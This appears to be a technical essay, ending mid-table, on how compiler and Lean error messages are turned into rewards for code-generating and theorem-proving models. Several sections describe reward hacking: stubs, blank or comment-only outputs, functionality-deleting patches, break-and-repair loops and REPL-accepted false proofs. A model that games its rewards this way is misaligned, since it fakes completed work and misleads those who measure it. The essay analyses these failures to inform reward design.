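# Compiler-error rewards in code-generation reinforcement learning and what they predict for theorem provers

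## How error messages are turned into rewards

Reinforcement learning from compiler feedback trains language models to write computer programs. The model writes a program, a compiler or interpreter tries to run it, and a training algorithm uses the outcome to make good programs more likely. Researchers have built such systems since 2018, and many of them score different kinds of failure differently. A program that runs but fails its tests may score higher than one that crashes, which may score higher than one that does not compile. The idea has since spread to Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A failed Lean proof also produces error messages, which designers can turn into a score.

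A model can learn to game these rewards, raising its score without bringing the program or proof any closer to being correct. Code models have been trained with these rewards for longer than provers have, so their record is the obvious place to look for what provers might learn. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers on rewards for programming tasks. For writing code from a description, it recommends compiling and testing as the main reward wherever tests exist.

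### A Python program

Suppose the task is to return the mean of a list of numbers. Two lines are enough:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Without the colon at the end of the first line, Python cannot parse the file, so it prints a `SyntaxError` and runs nothing. If the function has the colon but uses `sum(x)` instead of `sum(xs)`, the file loads, and the mistake appears only when a test calls the function and gets `NameError: name 'x' is not defined`. If the only mistake is `/ 2` in place of `/ len(xs)`, nothing crashes and the answer is right for every list of two numbers, so only a test with a list of another length is likely to expose it. "Correct" here means that the code passes the tests it is given. The version printed above does, though an empty list would crash it with a division by zero.

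C and Java compilers check that every variable is declared and that types fit together, so they reject a program with an undeclared variable before it runs. Python leaves nearly all of these checks to run time, so a Python program that compiles is guaranteed little more than valid syntax. A misspelt variable in a branch that no test enters goes unpenalised. The language therefore affects the reward when different kinds of failure are scored differently. CodeRL, a system from 2022, gives −1 for a compile error, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for a failed test and +1 for passing every test. On that scale, an undeclared variable would earn a Java program −1 and a Python program −0.6, provided a test reached it.

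Another version of the function, `def mean(xs): return 0`, is a stub, a program with its real content removed. It loads and runs but fails almost any test.

### A Lean proof

In Lean a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof is a term (a formal expression) that has this type, so checking a proof amounts to checking a type. People seldom write the term by hand. They write tactics, which The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* defines as programs that modify a proof state, a list of goals still to prove. A tactic closes the current goal, replaces it with further goals, or fails. The following proof needs only one tactic and adapts an example from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026):

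```lean
theorem swap_sides (m n : Nat) (h : m = n) : n = m := by
  exact h.symm
```

Here `m` and `n` are natural numbers, `h` is the assumption that m = n, and the goal is n = m. The tactic `exact` supplies a term that must match the goal exactly, and `h.symm` is the assumption with its two sides swapped.

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the several stages in which Lean processes this text. The parser turns characters into a syntax tree. If the `:=` is missing, it stops with a message of the form `unexpected token …; expected ':='`, which is Lean's closest equivalent to Python's syntax error.

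The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's much simpler core language, running the tactics as it goes. Here, `exact h.symm` closes the only goal, and the elaborator has a finished term to pass on. Most errors arise at this stage. For example, `exact h` would give a `type mismatch`, because `h` has type m = n and the goal has type n = m, and `exact k` would give ``Unknown identifier `k` ``. The Lean Language Reference notes that in a longer proof, the second message often means only that a module import is missing. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 explains in its *Tactics* chapter that a proof that stops too early produces an error listing the remaining goals.

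In the last step, the kernel, a small type checker, examines the finished term. It exists to catch bugs in the elaborator, which is large and which users can extend, so the worst result of a faulty tactic is a confusing error message and not a wrong theorem. Our one-line proof passes. When kernel errors occur, they usually point to a fault in Lean's own machinery. Morozov (2025), in *Another '(kernel) declaration has metavariables' error*, posted a few lines that triggered the message in the title, which means that the term still contained unfilled holes. A Lean developer replied that this was "definitely a bug". In an earlier thread, which Drummond (2024) had opened about another kernel message, Eric Wieser said that, in general, a kernel error means either that the check hit a resource limit or that an earlier stage made a mistake and did not detect it.

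Nearly all the information a reward can use about a failed proof comes from the elaborator. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) counted the error messages that two trained provers triggered. For a Kimina prover on miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, three messages made up just over half of the total: a failure of `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities (22.6%), an unknown identifier (16.3%) and unsolved goals (13.6%). For the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 on PutnamBench, which has 660 harder competition problems, failures inside a tactic alone made up almost 30%. None of the common messages listed in the paper is labelled as a kernel error.

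A training program usually receives all this through a wrapper such as the Lean REPL, which accepts Lean code and returns structured messages. Each message has a severity, which The Lean Language Reference grades as information, warning or error. In the sample output on Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, a type mismatch produces an error, but `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, produces only a warning. A reward function that checked only for errors would therefore give full reward to a proof consisting of the word `sorry`. Warnings are mostly harmless, and *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a reward that ignores them as long as compilation and verification succeed. A designer who does the same needs a separate test for `sorry`.

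### Learning from a score on the whole output

Call the task $x$ and a complete program or proof $y$. The policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, writes $y$ when given $x$. Training samples outputs from the policy, scores each with a reward $R(y)$, and tries to raise the average:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(y)].$$

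Nobody can differentiate a compiler, so $R$ has to stay a black box. Fortunately the gradient does not need its derivative. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

Policy gradient methods sample some outputs and shift the model's parameters to make each output more likely in proportion to its reward. The update doesn't take into account the reason for the reward, so if a program scores well, every token in it becomes more likely, including the ones that had nothing to do with the score.

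Raw rewards make for noisy updates, so practitioners subtract a baseline $b$ and use $R(y) - b$. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, the average gradient stays the same. What changes is the meaning of a single update, since an output now gains probability only if it did better than expected. PPO, the algorithm behind several of the code systems, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. A cheaper method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, write the resulting group-relative advantage of attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, as

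$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and it takes the place of $R(y)$ in the update for every token of that attempt.

Most systems also add a KL penalty, $-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which training started and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty keeps the policy close to the code or proofs it could already write. This limits gaming, but only by limiting every kind of change, so a model that is learning to solve hard problems is penalized as much per unit of divergence as one that is learning to write stubs.

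### Why designers grade failures

The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a task is so hard that every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards equal their mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability $1 - (1-p)^G$. *Leanabell-Prover* samples 32 proofs per theorem. At a success rate of one in a thousand, about 3% of such groups would contain a correct proof, and the computing time spent on the other 97% would be wasted.

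Masud and colleagues name this sparsity as the main challenge in rewarding both code generation and program repair. Kim and Yun raise it for theorem proving and address it by rewarding error-free steps inside a failed proof. Other designers add credit for resembling a reference solution or train a separate model to judge intermediate steps. Grading failures by their error messages is probably the most tempting remedy, since the compiler has already produced the messages and the method needs neither a reference solution nor a second model.

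The effect on the update is larger than the numbers on the scale suggest. Imagine eight attempts at the `mean` task. Seven have syntax errors and score −1 on CodeRL's scale. The eighth is the stub that returns 0, which runs, fails its test and scores −0.3. The group mean is −0.9125 and the standard deviation about 0.23, so the stub's advantage is roughly +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. Now take a pass/fail reward and a group with one correct program and seven failures. The correct program's advantage is also +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation has cancelled the size of the gap between the levels, and the minus sign in front of 0.3 has no force once the baseline is lower still. (CodeRL itself predates this formula and uses a learned critic, but any baseline that sits below −0.3 has the same effect on the sign.)

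Learning to write programs that run is a sensible first stage, since a policy that cannot write valid syntax will never pass a test. But if stubs are much easier to find than solutions, the policy may start producing them almost every time. When all eight attempts are stubs, each scores −0.3, every advantage is zero, and training stalls as it did under the pass/fail reward. A correct program would still earn the highest reward, but the policy is now less likely to write one.

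### Partial credit and false passes

The stub exploits partial credit, meaning the differences in reward between attempts that all fail. It gets a higher reward than a worse failure would, but it is no closer to computing a mean. The test results still show that it failed.

A version of `mean` could instead recognise the particular lists in the tests and return stored answers for them. It would be a false pass, because it would pass every test and receive the full reward without doing the task. This is a different kind of damage from the stub's because it makes the measure of success wrong as well as the reward. The reported pass rate rises along with the reward, and an evaluation that uses the same tests will show progress. Better tests would catch this program but wouldn't help with the stub, which already fails the existing tests.

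Lean is well defended against false passes. Its kernel checks a proof of the general statement, whereas a test suite tries only a handful of cases, so stored answers cannot get a false theorem past it. The weak points are in the software around the kernel. *LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for proof search, reports that its prover found 12 incorrect proofs on miniF2F that the Lean REPL accepted. The REPL could run a proof one tactic at a time, and Morrison (2025) confirmed in *request for help on the REPL* that it never sent proofs built this way to the kernel. One example in that discussion "proved" 1 = 0 by citing the theorem it was meant to prove. When users submitted the whole declaration at once, Lean reported the error. The maintainers merged a repair in April 2025, found that it rejected a large class of valid proofs, and merged a correction the next day. The flaw did not affect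 LeanTree's reported results because its developers had checked every proof again with Lean directly. *Aristotle* (2025), a later prover, takes the same precaution. It writes each finished proof to a self-contained file, runs the file through Lean and inspects which axioms the proof uses.

The axioms matter because they expose uses of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean turns both `sorry` and incomplete proofs into an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof, and that the command `#print axioms` reveals it. The chapter groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones. For proofs that may be malicious, it recommends `comparator`, a stricter tool that builds the proof in a sandbox and confirms that the theorem is still the one originally posed. No checker can determine whether the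 formal statement means what its author intended.

All of these safeguards concern the top of the reward scale. The kernel accepts or rejects a finished term, and it gives the same result for an incomplete proof whether one line is missing or fifty. To reward some failed proofs more than others, the designer has to rank them using the elaborator's messages. These show where an attempt failed, but that doesn't measure how close it came to succeeding. Kim and Yun point out that a tactic without an error is a logically sound step even if it contributes nothing to closing the goal. A reward that added up such steps would rank a long series of harmless steps above a short proof that failed at the one difficult point. The kernel's soundness would not change this ranking, which is a prediction from the reward's definition and was not observed in the cases above.

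## RLAssist: a reward for reducing the number of compiler errors

The simplest way to rank two programs that both fail to compile is to count their error messages. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction*, Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2018) trained a policy with a reward based on that count. Their system, RLAssist, repairs C programs written by students in an introductory course. It targets typographic errors, such as a missing brace or a semicolon where a comma belongs. The only compiler output it uses is the number of error messages. Gupta and colleagues left out the line numbers because compilers often report the wrong location.

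### Editing with a cursor

RLAssist edits a student's program rather than writing one from scratch, so the state is the program text and the position of a cursor. The policy is a small recurrent network with a vocabulary of 91 tokens. Its input is a simplified version of the program in which nearly all variable and function names share one token and all numbers share another.

Two actions move the cursor, either one token to the right or to the start of the next line. The cursor cannot move backward, so the policy gets a single pass through the program. The other actions edit the text at the cursor. The policy can insert or delete only five kinds of token (semicolons, parentheses, braces, periods and commas), and it can make four fixed replacements, such as a comma for a semicolon. After each edit, the environment, meaning the software that carries out the actions, counts the errors again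 and rejects the edit if it added any. To count errors, it uses the known correct version of the program if it has one, and otherwise the GNU C compiler's messages. An episode ends when the program compiles, when the cursor passes the last token, or after 100 steps.

RLAssist subtracts 0.005 from the reward at every step. It subtracts a further 0.025 for an edit, since checking the edit requires running the compiler. An edit that removes at least one error earns an intermediate reward of 0.045, and a program that compiles earns 1. The intermediate reward is partial credit, because the policy receives it even if the program never compiles.

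One of the paper's examples is a tax calculator with two errors, a semicolon in place of a comma on line 4 and a missing closing brace on line 12. The trained policy moves to line 4 and replaces the semicolon, for a reward of 0.045 minus 0.03 in penalties. It then moves to line 12 and inserts the brace, and the program compiles.

Gupta and colleagues tested RLAssist on 6,975 student programs with 16,766 error messages. The programs came from 93 exercises, and the policy never trained on the exercises it was tested on. It repaired 26.6% of the programs completely and resolved 39.7% of the messages. DeepFix, an earlier system that learned from pairs of broken and correct programs, repaired 23.3% and resolved 30.8%. The published version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Syntactic Error Repair in Student Programs* (Gupta, Kanade and Shevade, 2019), reports a lower complete-repair rate of 24.4%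 for a policy trained without supervision. A program counts as repaired if it compiles, and none of these measures involves running it.

For a tenth of the training programs, the 2018 policy followed a ready-made sequence of correct actions instead of choosing its own. Without these demonstrations, it made no progress in 1.5 million episodes. Gupta and colleagues blame the edit penalty, which discouraged the policy from trying more than about five edits per episode. The reward values support this explanation. The penalty for an edit is 0.025 larger than for a cursor movement, and the reward for removing an error is 0.045. Leaving the final reward aside, an edit has to remove an error more than five times in nine to be worth making, and an untrained policy succeeds far less often. When they set the edit penalty to zero, the policy learned to resolve nearly 70% of the training messages in the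 same number of episodes. After further training, it slightly outperformed DeepFix on the test programs.

### Breaking a program to repair it again

The intermediate reward pays for removing an error and charges nothing for adding one. Suppose the environment accepted every edit. In the tax calculator, the policy could replace the semicolon on line 4 and collect 0.045, put the semicolon back, and replace it again for another 0.045. The missing brace on line 12 would keep the program from compiling, so the episode would go on. Each cycle takes two steps, and its value depends on the edit penalty:

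| | Edit penalty 0.025 | Edit penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the error back | −0.030 | −0.005 |
| Removing it again | +0.015 | +0.040 |
| One full cycle | −0.015 | +0.035 |

With the original penalty, the loop reduces the total reward. With no penalty, fifty cycles fit into an episode and would add up to a reward of 1.75, while the reward for a program that compiles is 1. RLAssist also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, which lowers the total for fifty cycles to about 1.1. This is still slightly more than the policy could get by repairing the whole program in its first step.

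The rejection rule prevents this loop by stopping the policy from putting the semicolon back. The error count cannot rise, so a program that starts with three errors can yield the intermediate reward at most three times. The test programs averaged 2.4 error messages each, which would cap the total intermediate reward at roughly 0.11 per program on average.

Gupta and colleagues introduced the rule to keep the policy away from programs that were getting harder to repair and to prevent arbitrary changes, not to prevent the loop. They do not report that any policy attempted the loop, which is inferred here from the reward values alone. But in the run without an edit penalty, only the rule kept the loop from earning a net positive reward.

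A more recent reward for language models has a similar gap. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) describes a model that repairs short programs over several turns. The model earns 1 when the program passes its tests after not passing them in the previous turn, and loses 0.5 if it fails to exit after a successful repair. A model that broke the program and repaired it again would therefore lose 0.5 and then earn 1, though this loop, like the earlier one, is calculated from the reward rules rather than observed. Training could encourage it only if the algorithm credits a turn with the rewards of later turns, because the turn that breaks the program is itself penalized.

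### Potential-based shaping

There is a general way to remove such loops without rejecting any edits. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

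$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor (0.99 in RLAssist, and 1 if later rewards count in full). Over an episode of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy does not affect the starting state, so the extra reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

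For a compiler, the natural potential is $\Phi(s) = -w\,n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is the number of errors and $w$ is a positive weight. With $\gamma = 1$, removing an error gives a reward of $w$ and adding one gives $-w$. The total reward for the semicolon loop is then zero, and any per-step penalty makes it negative.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a difference in potential may make a worse policy the best one. RLAssist's intermediate reward is not a difference in potential, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover it. RLAssist relies instead on the rejection rule, which changes what the policy can do rather than its reward.

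Such a loop occurred in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen (2016) quotes in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded a learning system for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The system drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) applies the theorem to coding agents, language models that edit a project step by step. Errors and warnings enter the potential with a negative weight, so adding one lowers the reward by as much as removing one raises it. The count affects the reward only if it covers the same files or stretch of code as before, because otherwise an agent could lower the count by checking less code. Zhang also adds a penalty for failed tool calls, such as an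 edit that conflicts with the current text, and notes that the theorem does not cover this penalty, which may change the best policy.

Because the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, shaping cannot give lasting credit for fixing only some of the errors. If two episodes start from the same program with five errors, and one ends with three errors and the other with all five, the theorem requires both to receive the same total from shaping, $5w$ with $\gamma = 1$. The first episode receives some of it earlier, which can speed up learning. A model that writes a whole program and gets one score at the end has no earlier steps at which to receive a reward. If that score ranks one failed program above another, the difference cannot come from a potential that satisfies the theorem, so the guarantee does not apply. A correct program may still earn the most, but that depends on the reward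 scale.

### Deletion as a universal repair

Another weakness of a potential based on the error count is that deleting a faulty line lowers the count as much as repairing it. A final reward for passing tests may compensate for this, since a program with a missing part will often fail them. RLAssist's final reward is for compiling, so it does not compensate for deletions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OrdinalFix* that deleting every token of a broken program produces "a compilable but useless program". They assume for simplicity that the empty program always compiles, so a program of 200 tokens can always be repaired with at most 200 deletions. (In practice, a C program needs at least a `main` function before it can be linked and run.) This repair requires no knowledge of the error. A policy free to use it would score 100% on the measure on which RLAssist scored 26.6%, and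 every repair would be a false pass.

Penalizing edits can discourage wholesale deletion. The student programs had between 75 and 450 tokens. At RLAssist's full penalty of 0.03 per edit, emptying even the shortest would incur a total penalty of 2.25, more than twice the final reward of 1. With the edit penalty set to zero, the remaining penalties would total only 0.375. But RLAssist's policy could not have emptied a program anyway, because it has no action that deletes a word or a number. The worst it can do is misplace punctuation. For example, a missing brace can often go on any of several lines, and the program may compile with each placement but behave differently.

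The restriction also prevents RLAssist from adding a missing variable declaration. OrdinalFix can change any token. It avoids wholesale deletion by looking for the repair with the fewest edits, searching all repairs with one edit, then all those with two, and so on. On almost the same set of student programs, it made 5,757 of 6,978 compile (82.5%). But even the smallest repair can be wrong. One of the paper's toy examples is the line `x = z`, which lacks a semicolon and assigns a value of the wrong type. Two edits turn it into `x = x;`, which satisfies the rules of the toy language but has no effect.

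### Patches that remove functionality

Deletion also turned up in systems whose repairs had to pass tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined patches from GenProg, RSRepair and AE, three programs that repaired bugs in large C projects. Each generated many candidate patches and accepted those that passed the project's test suite. None of them trained a policy, so their results show what a search finds when it optimises for tests but may not hold for reinforcement learning with the same score.

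Of GenProg's 414 reported patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one test input but passed because the test scripts were faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual sign that it finished without an error. For PHP, the testing software used the patched copy of PHP to run the test script itself and checked only part of the exit code, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success.

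Qi and colleagues then looked at the patches that did give the right output on every test. They counted a patch as a deletion if it had the same effect as removing a single statement or block, or as inserting one `return` or `exit` that skips the code after it.

| System | Patches that pass every test | Equivalent to one deletion | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
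| RSRepair | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

Of the 181 patches, 163 (90%) only removed functionality. Typically one test triggered a bug in some feature and no other test used that feature, so removing the feature was enough to pass all the tests. In libtiff, the bug was a faulty check against integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code remotely.

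To see how much the more elaborate search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed every test for 27 of the 105 bugs, as many as AE and more than GenProg's 18. It correctly patched three of the bugs, at least as many as the other systems did.

Better tests stopped GenProg's false passes but did not lead it to correct repairs. When Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it found 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. This may be partly because the score was sparse. GenProg ranks candidates by the number of tests they pass, and most of the buggy programs initially failed only one test, so for those programs no score was possible between that of the original bug and a complete pass.

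Later repair systems restricted their search, much as RLAssist had restricted its edits. In a survey of automated program repair, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) describe lists of forbidden changes known as anti-patterns. One anti-pattern prohibits removing `return` statements, `exit` calls and assertions, because such a patch probably hides the error instead of repairing it. The survey also gives the example of a memory leak "repaired" by deleting the line that allocates the memory.

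### When the model writes everything

A language model that writes a whole program or proof has none of RLAssist's limits. It can use any token and leave out any part of the task, and the environment has no earlier version to compare with the output, so it cannot reject the output for having more errors. If the model gets one score for the finished text, it cannot earn extra reward by adding errors and then fixing them. It can do so if it revises its work over several turns and earns a reward for each improvement. In both settings, the model can leave out parts that might cause errors. A reward for compiling alone can favour blank output, and a reward based on the number of errors in Lean can favour a proof without the steps that failed.

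Without these limits, the reward has to rule out the bad repairs that RLAssist's environment prevented. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to repair C++ programs that do not compile. A much larger model judges each repair and assigns it to one of four classes: a genuine fix, a trivial deletion, an excessive modification or an invalid fix. A genuine fix earns 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it compiles. Everything else earns zero, including a program that compiles only because the faulty code was deleted. Sun and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the reward still depends on the judge being right. If it mistakes a deletion for a genuine fix, the model receives the full reward when the program compiles. A repair that it judges genuine also earns 0.5 even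 if it does not compile.

A mechanical check is more predictable but narrower. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) studied coding agents repairing violations of a project's rules, with a check for deleted or emptied files. The check significantly raised the rate of successful repairs for two models, Haiku and Sonnet. Another model, Fable, kept files it would otherwise have deleted, but in one project nine of its rewrites did not compile. The check also missed deletions inside a file. For example, removing a validator from a file satisfied a rule about how parts of the project may depend on each other.

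## CompCoder and PPOCoder: a reward for code that compiles

CompCoder and PPOCoder are language models that write code without RLAssist's limits. Most of their tasks had no tests, so the compiler was the only automatic check on a finished program. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave CompCoder a reward of +1 if its output compiled and −1 if it did not (*Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, 2022). Shojaee, Jain and colleagues kept this reward for PPOCoder and added credit for resembling a known solution (*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

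### CompCoder and blank output

CompCoder starts from CodeGPT, a language model trained on source code, and has two tasks in Python. In code completion, the model finishes a function whose last tokens have been removed. In text-to-code generation, it writes a whole function from a description. `codeop`, a standard Python module used by interactive interpreters, serves as the compiler and checks only the code's syntax.

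After ordinary training on the functions in the dataset, training alternates between two stages. In one, PPO trains the model on the compiler reward with a KL penalty. In the other, the model trains on the dataset functions again, together with a discriminator, a small added network that learns to predict whether a program compiles. At test time the model writes several candidates, and the discriminator picks the one it rates most likely to compile.

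Wang and colleagues warn that a string of whitespace compiles. In text-to-code generation, a blank output therefore earns the full reward. In completion, a blank ending works whenever the part already given is valid by itself. Suppose the model has to complete this version of `mean`:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

If the cut falls after the second line, a blank ending is a false pass because it compiles but makes the function return `None`. If the cut falls after `total /`, the model has to supply a divisor, but `1` compiles and is also a false pass.

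The paper adds that reinforcement learning "is good at making use of this", and the resulting code compiles but differs greatly from what the model would otherwise have written. The paper gives no sample or count of blank outputs, so this is closer to a warning than a documented case of gaming the reward.

Besides the KL penalty, CompCoder has two explicit guards. It requires the policy to write at least as many tokens as the cut removed, or at least 96 in text-to-code generation, and it counts whitespace-only output as a bad case. The repeated training on real functions, which Wang and colleagues introduced to keep the KL penalty stable, probably helps too. But Python also accepts text that contains only comments, so 96 tokens of comments would compile and pass both guards. Only the KL penalty and the training on real functions would discourage such output. The paper does not report any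 cases of it.

For completions of 25 tokens, the compilation rate rose from 46.84% to 94.48%. Edit similarity, which measures how few single-character changes separate the output from the original code, hardly moved. The paper also reports how much each component contributed:

| Version | Edit similarity | Compilation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 64.47 | 46.84 |
| With the discriminator in training | 65.46 | 64.88 |
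| With reinforcement learning | 64.71 | 76.48 |
| With both | 64.43 | 83.14 |
| With both, and the discriminator choosing the output | 64.53 | 94.48 |

Reinforcement learning without the discriminator accounts for about 30 points of the 48-percentage-point gain. The last 11 points came from choosing among candidates, which doesn't change the policy. The gain shrank to 33 points for completions of 45 tokens. In text-to-code generation, the compilation rate rose from 70.3% to 96.2%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that compiling does not guarantee correctness and name unit tests as future work.

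### How far a KL penalty protects

With the penalty, the reward for an output $y$ becomes

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)},$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the penalty's coefficient. The average of the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose the starting model gives a blank output a log-probability of −40, or less than one chance in $10^{17}$, and its ordinary code compiles about 47% of the time, like CodeGPT's. A policy that stays exactly as it was earns an average of 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06 and pays no penalty. A policy that always writes blanks earns 1 and pays $40\beta$. Writing blanks is therefore the better of the two only if

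$$1 - 40\beta > -0.06, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \beta < \frac{1.06}{40} \approx 0.027.$$

Wang and colleagues call $\beta$ a constant but do not state its value. PPOCoder used 0.1 for completion, 0.05 for writing programs from descriptions and 0.01 for translating between languages, so its values fall on both sides of this threshold.

The comparison leaves out a third policy that beats both. It writes the same programs as the starting model but only the ones that compile. It earns the full reward of 1, and its divergence from the starting model is just $-\log 0.47 \approx 0.76$, compared with 40 for blanks. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a formula for the best policy under any reward with a KL penalty:

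$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. CompCoder's reward is the same for everything that compiles, so the formula multiplies the probability of every such output by the same factor. Blanks become no more common relative to honest code that compiles. In the illustration, the best policy would still write them only about once in $10^{17}$ attempts, for any positive $\beta$.

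If a model trained with this penalty ends up writing blanks, its training has failed to find the best policy. That can happen because each update depends on the outputs the policy happened to sample, and because the best policy scores only slightly higher than writing blanks when the coefficient is small. At $\beta$ = 0.001, writing only honest code that compiles scores just 0.04 higher, and at $\beta$ = 0 the two score the same.

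The penalty is weaker against stubs because real code contains some. If one in a thousand of the starting model's outputs is a stub, such as a function that only returns `None`, a policy that always writes stubs has a divergence of 6.9 instead of 40. That policy then scores higher than the unchanged model for any $\beta$ below about 0.15, which includes all three of PPOCoder's values. So a model that games a compiler reward with a KL penalty is more likely to write something that looks like the beginning of a real program than an empty string.

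### One-line functions and blank pages

A year before CompCoder, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, tested a compiler reward without a KL penalty. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Python functions, then gave it a reward of 1 for each function that passed the `codeop` check and 0 otherwise. The pass rate rose quickly from 56%, but the functions became much shorter and simpler, and most had only one line in the body. A typical sample is a method called `get` that returns one stored value. Two measures of diversity improved, but the paper attributes this to the shorter outputs.

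This model's only task was to produce Python, so a one-line function fully met it, but the experiment does show that the reward favours code with fewer places for an error. In a second run, the reward for a function that compiled was its probability under the original model. The policy ended up writing one short function, `set_OwnerId`, over and over, and every copy compiled. A third method trained the model to imitate its own original distribution with the faulty programs removed, rather than to maximise a reward. The formula for the best policy approaches this filtered distribution as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. Compilation improved with only a slight loss of length, so the model could produce more valid syntax without falling back on one-line functions.

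*BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write small web apps in React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces. In one run, the reward came only from the compiler and a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code. The compilation rate rose to about 74%, but the apps rendered as blank pages, and another model's ratings of the screenshots stagnated.

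The paper prints one of these apps, a planner for crop rotation. It begins plausibly, with a heading and labelled boxes for the number of plots and crops, but the rest is repeated, meaningless words. The compilation check included opening the app in a browser, but a blank page does not raise an error. Each configuration was trained only once, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. It is still a documented case of gaming, in which the policy learned to produce the opening of a real program rather than an empty file.

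### PPOCoder's reward

PPOCoder adds information about what the program should contain. It starts from CodeT5, another language model for code, which Shojaee and colleagues first trained on each task in the ordinary way. For an output $\hat{y}$ and a reference solution $y$, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{cs}}(\hat{y}) + R_{\text{ast}}(\hat{y}, y) + R_{\text{dfg}}(\hat{y}, y) - \beta R_{\text{kl}}.$$

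The first term is the compiler signal, +1 or −1. (Where tests exist, PPOCoder uses CodeRL's four-level reward instead.)

The second term compares syntax trees, which show how a program's expressions and statements nest, and equals the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the output. The third compares data-flow graphs, whose edges show where each variable gets its value. In the longer version of `mean`, for example, an edge runs from `xs` to `total`. This term is the share of the reference's edges that also occur in the output. Both shares lie between 0 and 1 and, like the compiler signal, are applied at the end of the output, while the KL penalty applies at every token.

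Shojaee and colleagues added the matching terms because the compiler signal alone was too sparse. A program can earn this partial credit without compiling. During training, PPOCoder samples each token only from the five most likely under the current policy, so it never generates a continuation that begins with a less likely token. Sampling from the whole vocabulary gave worse results.

PPOCoder raised the compilation rate from 52.14% to 97.68% on the same kind of 25-token completion as CompCoder's. Edit similarity rose from 68.54 to 69.22, and the share of completions identical to the original code barely changed, from 42.61% to 42.63%.

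For translation, the model converted programs between C++, Java, Python, C#, PHP and C. The average gain in compilation rate ranged from 6 to 22 percentage points across the paper's six groups of language pairs. For Java to Python, the rate rose from 60.61% to 92.14%, but for C to C++ it stayed at 46.40%.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed parts of the reward for Java-to-Python translation. The compiler signal alone improved results only slightly, which they attribute to its sparsity. The matching terms produced most of the improvement, as the following compilation rates show. All the trained versions include the KL penalty.

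| Matching terms in the reward | Without compiler signal | With compiler signal |
|---|---|---|
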